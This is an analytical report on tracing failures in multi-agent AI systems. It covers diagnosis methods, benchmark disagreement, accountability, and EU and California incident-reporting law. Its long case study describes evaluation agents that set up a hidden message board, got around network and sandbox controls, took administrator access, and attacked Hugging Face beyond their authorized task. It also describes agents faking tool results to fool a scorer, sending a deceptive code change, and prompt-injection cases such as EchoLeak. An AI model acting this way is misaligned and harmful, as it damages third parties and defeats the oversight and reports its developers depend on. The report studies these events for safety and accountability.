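Suppose an investigator knows only that the submitted figure has no source. If the orchestrator worked properly, neither the researcher nor the verifier did. So either the orchestrator alone was faulty, or the researcher and the verifier both were. The trace then shows that the orchestrator submitted the researcher's figure unchanged after the verifier passed it, which rules out the first possibility. The remaining diagnosis is that the researcher and the verifier were both faulty, and the method doesn't require choosing between them.

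The result depends on the workflow's rules. If they had never required the verifier to check for a source, only the researcher would be at fault on the same evidence. The method finds departures from a design, so it can't reveal that the design lacked a necessary rule.

*Diagnosing Coordination Faults in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech, 2007) extended this approach to disagreements between agents. Earlier work had looked for faults inside individual agents, but a team can also fail because its members hold different beliefs about their shared task. For example, the researcher might believe that estimates are acceptable while the verifier believes that every figure comes from a published account. Each acts reasonably on its own belief, so the fault is the disagreement between them.

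Kalech modelled which combinations of actions and beliefs were compatible, then searched for sets of agents that could account for a conflict. He also studied a stricter approach, abductive diagnosis, in which the proposed faults must explain what happened, not just be consistent with it. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as teams grow. In his tests, which included physical robots, more accurate diagnosis generally required more computation or communication. For large teams, he reduced the work by querying only a few representative agents.

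Applying this to language-model agents would be difficult because their instructions and messages are mostly in ordinary language. Someone would have to turn an instruction like "check the researcher's work" into precise rules before software could test whether the verifier had followed them. The approach seems most practical for parts of a workflow that already have strict rules, such as permissions and approval limits.

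### How far experts agree

The three experts who labelled Who&When marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their own labels as uncertain. These figures don't measure how often the experts disagreed, since an expert can be unsure of a label the others would accept or confident of one they would reject. Zhang and colleagues note that several agents had often made mistakes, and that judging which mistake was the most serious could be subjective.

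TraceElephant's annotators had fuller records and more specific rules, but their first independent labels also differed. Disagreement was 28 per cent of the level expected by chance for the agent (alpha 0.72) and 36 per cent for the step (alpha 0.64). Alpha can be calculated only from traces that at least two people labelled. The paper describes dividing the traces among the three annotators but does not say how many traces more than one of them labelled, so the precision of these figures is uncertain.

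In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept disagreements among their annotators instead of resolving them. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 logs from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent and marked each step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent.

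The analysts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so counts starting with code as a mistake, while another considers it acceptable.

These percentages probably overstate disagreement about the main cause. The experts could mark any number of steps, so two of them might agree on the most important mistake but differ on minor ones. Still, they all had at least five years of relevant experience, and some had more than ten, so inexperience is unlikely to explain so much disagreement.

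### What this means for accuracy scores

A method can diagnose a run correctly and still be marked wrong if the benchmark uses a different rule for choosing the cause. In the revenue example, a method that names the verifier would be right under TraceElephant's rule and wrong under the earliest-error rule. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model. Comparisons within one benchmark, such as the finding that GPT-4o did better when it could see the agents' inputs, are safer because the labels stay the same.

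Ambiguous labels also limit the score that a method can reasonably achieve. Suppose that 30 per cent of runs have two equally good answers, and the benchmark accepts only one. A method that always gives a good answer, choosing at random when there are two, would score 85 per cent. The best step-level scores on Who&When are far lower, at about 50 per cent even on the short logs, so ambiguity on this scale would explain only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

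In and colleagues attribute the poor results in earlier studies to the benchmarks' assumption of a single cause, not to a lack of ability in the models. They asked each model for three diagnoses of every log, ranked the steps by how often that model's diagnoses included them, and compared this ranking with the experts' ranking. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to steps that several experts marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the Captain-Agent logs and 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings.

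The models clearly did better than chance, but this doesn't establish the stronger claim. A ranking gets partial credit where a single answer would be marked wrong, and the models were newer than GPT-4o, which produced most of the original Who&When results. A fair test would score the same diagnoses of the same logs under both scoring systems. The result of 0.44 suggests that long runs remain difficult even when the scoring allows for several causes.

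Combining different models helped a little, with the best combinations scoring 0.82 on the Captain-Agent logs and 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs. Answers from different models also disagreed more than repeated answers from one model. That disagreement can help engineers, since a list with both the researcher and the verifier gives them two possible places to make a repair.

Rerunning the system could settle some disputes about labels, such as whether a correction by the verifier would have prevented the failure. Few studies do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three. But if a rerun showed that correcting either the researcher or the verifier would have prevented the failure, a benchmark would still need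 a rule for choosing between them, or a label that includes both.

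## Diagnosing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and intended them to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators first had to work out which agents had formed a team, whereas benchmark failures come with a known task, a fixed team and a label for the responsible step.

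Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second was written by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and did not see the company's report before publication.

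The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task requires an agent to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", data that proves it broke in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

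### The timeline

The agents shared a repository from which they could install software, and they used it to leave messages for one another. They then got around the controls that kept them off the internet, found exposed login credentials and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The table combines the dates from both reports:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did or noticed |
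|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left the first known note for others, during training | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the repository | Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the repository | An alert led responders to the evaluation, which they allowed to continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use put the repository out of service | Responders found the break-in and replaced the repository |
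| 7–8 July | A new message board appeared | OpenAI had restarted the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Some attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to identify its agents as the likely attackers |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its agents' involvement |

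Some dates differ between or within the accounts because they refer to different events. OpenAI's list of events begins on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the repository, while its narrative begins with a similar file on 8 May. Neither file appears to have been a message. The note of 12 May was a message, in which an agent asked other agents to upload a file it needed for its task.

OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR says an agent started the main board at about 23:00. METR also says this agent made test entries for seven hours before it asked for help, so the earlier time probably marks a test entry. However, METR found some agents were already exchanging messages elsewhere in the repository by 17:00.

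### What OpenAI understood during the outage

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI therefore had a largely correct description of the agents' behaviour a week before the outage, but did not recognize how serious that behaviour was.

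After the repository failed late on 4 July, responders found an unauthorized user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They treated this as a security breach and took the repository offline. They also withdrew a credential the agents shared, blocked the weakness the agents had exploited and reported it to the software's developer. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

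This diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The repair closed one route to administrator control, but the restarted evaluations still gave agents impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared repository. Within about two days of the replacement, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board by a different method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

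The repair also removed evidence, though it is unclear how much. OpenAI told METR that switching to a new repository on 6 July erased all the messages on the old board, but says in its report that it preserved the old repository's storage. These statements could both be true if the new repository started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. OpenAI can quote the 12 May note and give its time to the minute, so some record survived, perhaps in the agent's trace.

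OpenAI gave the outside investigators only one trace from before the switch, and they saw none of the board activity between 26 June and 6 July. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step took place in those ten days.

### Identifying the attackers

When Hugging Face disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These events showed what the attackers did inside its systems but did not identify them, and Hugging Face did not have their instructions or reasoning.

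OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to another ExploitGym run. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own breach. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network address of OpenAI's repository. Matching these three separate details required information from both companies, but did not depend on interpreting a model's reasoning.

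This is strong evidence of who carried out the attack, but it does not explain the agents' motives. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of several such incidents, therefore separates evidence of who acted from evidence of motive. It claims a cause only when the evidence can rule out rival explanations.

### The investigators' records

METR worked mainly from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the main message board, taken on 20 July. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million had the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of these 1.2 million were fragments of files, and together they made up roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The second was about 1,300 traces that included the agents' chains of thought.

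OpenAI first supplied about 285 traces, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample would exaggerate how common the attack was among the agents. OpenAI later searched for every ExploitGym trace from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board and supplied the 1,196 it found. To check whether any were missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the traces for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in these traces had written well over 95 per cent of the board's messages, although many traces were missing small parts.

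Even this larger collection contained only agents that had found the board, so METR could follow how those agents became attackers but could not compare them with agents that never found it.

The traces gave no times for individual actions, which makes it hard to tell which agent influenced another. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Three agents, for example, seem to have used a technique before the agent that made it popular, but METR says its estimated times may be wrong.

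Many traces were millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two collections of traces. One agent described how an attacking agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, but did not point out that this was deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

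GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so the attacker and the analyst may share any blind spot the model has about this kind of behaviour. That would be a common-cause failure. METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### Altered traces and other gaps

Investigators normally use tool records to check what an agent claims. In this case, at least 96 of the traces, or about 7 per cent, contained tool results the agents had faked. In one trace, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer, and METR found no case in which they wrote about altering traces to mislead people.

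The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to recognize. However, its search missed at least one known case, and more careful fakes would have been harder to find. METR saw no sign that agents had managed to change earlier entries in a trace.

OpenAI says none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's examples, unless OpenAI's monitors read a different log or OpenAI means only changes to existing entries. METR's account is better supported because it gives specific examples from the traces OpenAI provided.

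METR doesn't know why many agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. The 11 most important coordinators it had identified were all gone by early that day. It could not determine how these agents would have tried to pass their tasks if they had continued. It also could not rule out that the board was changed later, because agents had regained administrator access to the repository by 19 July, before OpenAI made the copy.

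### The search for a responsible agent

PHASEONE10841 started the main board and was the first agent to suggest looking for Hugging Face credentials, so a method that must attribute the failure to one agent might select it. But other agents had set up a separate board about five hours earlier, and agents had been leaving one another notes since May. If PHASEONE10841 had never posted, another agent would probably have started a similar board.

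Agents also invented other things more than once. One created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and another did the same about five hours later, apparently without knowing about the first. Removing the first agent would probably have changed little, as in the backup researcher example.

Counting instructions would point to an agent that was not a main coordinator of the attack. This agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But finding Hugging Face credentials was not one of its priorities.

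A third agent, 38148c, found working credentials on 10 July and shared them. The next morning, it was the first to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Participation then spread quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

With so many participants, the conditions they shared are more useful for preventing a recurrence than any agent's name. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its evidence on the tasks is striking. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and this 22 per cent supplied 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Compared task by task,

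(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a longer run. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps working and has more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

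### Competing explanations of motive

METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the scorer worked. In late July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's August report gives much the same account as Fortune and treats the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended.

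In METR's explanation, the agents did not need to steal the flags, because they had worked out how to calculate them soon after the new boards appeared. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also examine their traces and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore wanted either a genuine solution that used the specified flaw or a way to fool the scorer. Many had already decided that their task had no genuine solution.

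The agents were mistaken about OpenAI's scorer. It did not check how an agent obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. An agent could not easily discover this, because its run ended once it submitted an answer.

To compare the motives, METR's analysis agents examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They could assign several reasons to each agent:

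| Reason for joining | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or the record of another agent's attempt | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. This favours METR's explanation, but the difference between 97 and 89 is small. The categories also overlap, since an agent might want the record of another attempt for the solution it contained or to see how the scorer had responded. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

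The motive may also have changed over time. PHASEONE10841 first proposed looking for credentials to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The effort may have started as a search for useful examples, and most of the other agents may then have joined out of interest in the scorer. METR's explanation has better support for the agents that joined on 11 July, but the evidence does not rule out answer-seeking as an important motive.

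How to prevent a similar attack depends on why the agents attacked. If they wanted the answers, developers should make the answers harder to reach. If they acted on a false belief about the scorer, telling them how scoring worked might have removed much of their reason to attack, but it would also have let them pass with calculated flags.

Both explanations rely heavily on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. Lemieux and Abouzeid use words such as "believed" to describe that text and make no claim about mental states. The text is fairly good evidence that agents recognized the limits of their task, since some stated those limits explicitly. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

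What the agents did not write is weaker evidence than what they wrote. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting people but none did, and it found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. But a model can have a tendency that it does not mention, and the analysis agents may have missed relevant passages.

A more direct test would be to give the same model the same tasks and tell only some of its agents that the scorer accepts any correct flag. If METR is right, those agents should show much less interest in Hugging Face. METR could not run this test because it had no access to the internal model. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model, and says its own researchers cannot use it either.

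OpenAI searched its training records for how the agents acquired their tendencies, which even a correct account of the motive would not explain. In one task, an agent obtained the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received the reward. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

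These findings make it plausible that training encouraged the behaviour, but they come from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arise from training and deployment. The agreed scope of METR's own investigation did not cover the role of training.

### What reproductions can test

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a product's software and instructions rather than the simpler instructions used in research. OpenAI's report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, its coding product, in another. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model or give the number of runs.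 The result suggests that instructions and software have a large effect on the rate, but not that the simpler instructions caused the July attack.

OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer on saved traces from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These tests measure detection and don't show what caused the attack, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran them. Alerts also help only if they lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not stop the run.

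In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) use a stronger method to test causes. They rebuild a reported incident offline in two versions that differ only in the hazard named in the report as the cause. They run current models repeatedly in both versions and compare how often harm occurs, much as Canale and Soulis compare corrected runs with placebo runs.

The report attributed the Replit incident to the coding agent's development work sharing a live database with the public site. In the rebuilt version, running the software's tests could delete the live data. Current models deleted it in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it.

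Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of them. The five models they tested made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard, compared with at most 1 per cent without it. Correcting only the first harmful step removed the harm in 118 of 208 harmful runs.

The same method could test parts of OpenAI's explanation. For instance, researchers could give groups of agents identical impossible tasks, with and without a shared message board. If the agents coordinated only when they had the board, this would show that a board can produce coordination in the rebuilt setting. It would not establish what caused the original attack, because other conditions might also produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that researchers running a replication cannot see the company's logs.

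The model's history is also hard to reproduce. OpenAI says it trained the internal model while agents had access to the earlier message board and the internet. Its agents may therefore have learned to look for such channels. A different model might behave differently even in an exact copy of the July environment.

A failure to reproduce the attack would not rule out a proposed cause either. If none of 15 runs causes harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, according to Wang and colleagues, and even 30 harmless runs leave an upper limit of about 11 per cent. Rare behaviour is harder still to catch. Suppose that one agent in a thousand would start a message board. With 20,000 agents, at least one almost certainly would, but in a replication with 100 agents the chance is only

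1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about one in ten.

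## Who answers for a failure

OpenAI had to account for the July attack even though no single agent clearly caused it. Finding the agent that caused a failure is a different task from finding the person or firm that must explain it, compensate anyone harmed and keep it from happening again. An agent has no money to pay damages, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit cannot deter it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal attribution, the search for the agent that caused a failure, from principal attribution, the search for whoever authorized that agent's action. A principal is the person or organization for whom an agent acts.

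Principal attribution can fail even inside one company. If ten employees' agents all log in through one service account, the log may show that the account approved a payment but not which employee the agent was acting for. The same problem arises if one agent serves ten employees and the software doesn't record whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues believe that companies can close these gaps with existing identity standards.

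Causal attribution is harder. The records may be incomplete, the responsible step may be difficult to recognize, or the harm may have come from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues expect better record-keeping to solve the first two problems. That seems too optimistic, since Chen and colleagues found that a model often misses the responsible step even in a complete trace.

A company can decide in advance who will answer for each system, such as its owner or the person who approves its actions, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding which agent caused a failure. This works even when no agent is clearly at fault, but the accountable person still has to find out what to fix.

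### One order and five sets of records

Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order between two firms' agents. The order states a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

To see who would hold the evidence, suppose a café manager made the original request. The manager's agent comes from a software firm, runs on another company's model and places orders through an online platform.

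| Party | Records it could hold | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Café manager (user) | The request, and the accounts and permissions given to the agent | What the agent did with them |
| Software firm (deployer) | The agent's instructions, inputs, outputs and tool calls | How the supplier's agent read the order |
| Model developer | The model's version and training history, and perhaps its inputs and outputs | What happened after the model responded |
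| Ordering platform (tool provider) | The order it received, any errors and the order's status | Why the agent placed the order |
| Supplier | Its own agent's instructions, inputs and actions | What the café manager wanted |

Developers may delete some of these records before anyone needs them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If the agent placed the order on 1 February, a developer with that policy would delete its copy around 3 March, four days before the café expected its coffee. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. If the software firm had such an agreement, it would need its own copy.

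The chain of evidence is most likely to break between the software firm and the supplier. Each can search only its own logs, and the same agent may appear under different names in the two sets.

If the firms combined their logs, they would find that the supplier had received exactly what the buyer sent. To find the misunderstanding, they would also need to know how each agent interpreted the order. Reid and colleagues recommend logging these interpretations, although an agent's account of its own reasoning is imperfect evidence. The logs would not settle who should pay if the contract never said whether the quantity was in bags or crates.

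### The Australian report

The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it on 10 August 2026. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any action. An earlier report by Reid and colleagues covered only agents under one organization's control, whereas the new one also covers agents that deal with other organizations:

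| Setting | Shared rules | Evidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | It sets the rules for every agent | It can collect all the logs, if it kept them |
| Several organizations with an agreement | A contract or a platform's terms | Each holds part of the evidence, and they need a way to combine it |
| The open internet | None that every party has accepted | A firm may not know whose agent it dealt with, or whether it was an agent at all |

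If a company builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an agent instead, the company controls only part of the resulting system, and it may not notice the change.

One of the report's examples shows why the boundary between firms matters even when the cause is easy to find. A buyer authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked the limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer's own records would show when the limit changed and when the agent checked it. But the buyer cannot cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

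Price collusion is much harder to trace. Several sellers' agents may each learn that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices then stay high without the agents exchanging any messages. Each seller's log contains only its own price changes, so an investigator needs data from the whole market. The sellers also profit from the high prices, so they have little reason to investigate.

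For failures that cross a boundary, Reid and colleagues recommend three controls on evidence:

- A shared identity system, through which any participant can check which organization is behind an agent.
- A shared log that reveals whether anyone has altered it.
- A digital signature from each organization on the record of its own agents' actions.

A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It shows who vouched for a record, but the record may still be false. In the coffee example, both firms could honestly sign their logs and still disagree about the order.

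Other controls limit the damage or make disputes easier to settle. Participants can agree on the meaning of terms such as "delivery", allow a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final, and plan how they will respond together to a data leak.

The evidence for the risks is uneven. Reid and colleagues consulted companies including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, and found that few deliberately connect several agents. Some of their report's examples of dealings between firms still have a person on one side. Walmart, for instance, uses agents to negotiate with its suppliers' human negotiators. The report's real-world evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models.

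An assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, provides more direct evidence of hostile messages. It found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that other agents might read. A separate disclosure found that anyone could edit any existing post without logging in. An investigator could therefore read an altered version of the post that had influenced an agent, which is a good reason to keep logs that reveal tampering.

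The evidence that the controls work is weaker. Reid and colleagues say these could help in principle and leave each organization to choose among them. Their proposed shared log extends a practice that AIUC-1, an industry standard, applies to several principals within one organization. They don't report a trial in which separate firms used such a log to trace a failure.

One of their cases also shows that using different models, another common recommendation, does not always stop errors. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. A label on the file showing who had created it, and from what source, might have helped.

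### What an agent identifier can establish

An identifier that names only the model is of little use, because thousands of agents may run on that model. Reid and colleagues propose a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, linked to a named person who oversees that copy. When agents from different firms interact, each firm must also be able to verify the other's link.

Some payment systems already provide part of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. That could settle a dispute over who made the purchase, but an investigator would still need the agent's trace to determine whether the agent followed the cardholder's instructions.

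Identifiers may also stop working at the boundary between two vendors' products. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt incompatible systems, someone has to translate between them, and Reid and colleagues note that no institution clearly has that job.

Hostile agents are a more basic problem, because an agent that uses stolen credentials appears under the credential owner's name, and one with a bad reputation can return under a new identity unless the system prevents it. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack without relying on identifiers the agents presented. A registry would help most with agents whose owners want others to recognize them.

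Permanent identifiers could also let companies follow a user's activity across services. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing anonymized user and session identifiers instead. This protects users better, but an investigator will need help from whoever can link an identifier to a person.

### What an incident report should contain

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database rely on news articles and voluntary reports, so they rarely include the logs needed to find a cause. Ezell and colleagues propose a short report for every incident and a fuller set of records that companies keep in case investigators ask for them:

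| Subject | In the incident report | Available to investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for each model and software component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, non-sensitive settings and links to public documents | Information on training and design, and a history of changes |
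| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements and data collected | What the agent requested and received, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

They illustrate the need for this with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information. Public accounts of the flaw describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better labelling of untrusted text might fix the first fault but not the second.

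To tell these explanations apart, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defences. Public information was not enough. They did not have the full records, so the case doesn't establish whether those would have been enough.

Their proposal also needs an addition for failures that involve agents from different firms. It covers every model within a system but has no separate entry for another company's agent. An investigator could list that agent as a tool or a source of information, but would still need its identifier, its owner and a way to match the two firms' records of each message.

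### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers, which develop the systems or have them developed, and deployers, which use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The text of the amendment sets a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

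A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

The logging rules would only partly capture exchanges between agents. If one provider sells a team of agents as a single high-risk system, messages within the team can count as events in that system. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not explicitly require a log of every message, so a provider might decide that a list of actions is enough.

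When two firms' agents exchange messages, each firm must log only its own system, and only if that system is high-risk. The Act's logging articles don't require a shared identifier or a way to combine the logs. They would not cover the coffee order, because buying coffee is not a high-risk use. A private individual has no duties as a deployer, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If that person's agent applies for a loan from a bank's agent, the bank may hold the only log that the law requires.

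Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which do not include Article 73, so the reporting duty appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponement does cover the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which are in Section 1, so the duty may have little practical effect until December 2027.

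Reporting also depends on some diagnosis. After a death, a provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects that its system was a cause. But suppose one firm's agent sends a false reading to another firm's agent, which then shuts down the wrong machine. The second firm will notice the accident, but the first may not know its agent was involved.

Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for these companies, reports were to include a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use.

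California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of very large models regardless of how customers use the models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also covers incidents during a developer's internal use of its models, which matters for cases like the July attack.

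But its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although another part of the definition covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. These details are enough to alert the state, but not to trace a failure through several agents. The European rules cover fewer uses of AI but come closer to requiring an explanation, because Article 73 also obliges the provider to investigate.

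### Whether strict liability makes diagnosis unnecessary

A strict liability law could make the deploying firm pay for any harm its agents cause, even if the firm was not careless. A customer would not need to know which agent made the mistake or whether the model, the instructions or a tool caused it.

This is a good answer to part of the problem. Customers can rarely obtain the logs, and it would be unfair to make compensation depend on them. Customers would usually still have to show that the firm's system caused the harm, but that is much easier than finding the responsible step.

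The firm that pays will then want to recover money from others in the chain. Contracts can fix each firm's share in advance, which also avoids diagnosis but can discourage repairs. Suppose that failures in a chain of four firms cost customers $40,000 a year, and one firm could prevent 80 per cent of this by spending $10,000 a year on better checks. If the firms split the cost equally,

that firm's saving = ¼ × 80% × $40,000 = $8,000

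The checks would cost the firm $2,000 more than they would save it, so it has no financial reason to introduce them, even though they would prevent $32,000 of harm. If the other firms could trace their losses to its agent and charge it for them, the checks would save it $22,000 a year after costs.

A deployer that bore the whole loss would have a strong reason to prevent failures, but it would still have to know what to change. Otherwise, it could replace the model when the fault was in a tool, or add a human check at the wrong point. It could also prevent the harm without any diagnosis by no longer using agents, but it would then lose their benefits.

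Liability also affects which records firms keep. A deployer that expects to recover its losses has a reason to keep detailed logs, while a supplier that might have to reimburse it has a reason to keep few. The parties could agree in their contract to presume a firm at fault if it doesn't keep the records it promised.

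## Whether better diagnosis makes these systems safer

The full argument that diagnosis is a safety matter has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Teams of agents are growing and taking on more important work.
2. Their failures are harder to trace than those of a single agent.
3. If nobody traces a failure, it will happen again or engineers will repair the wrong thing.
4. Some failures cause serious harm.
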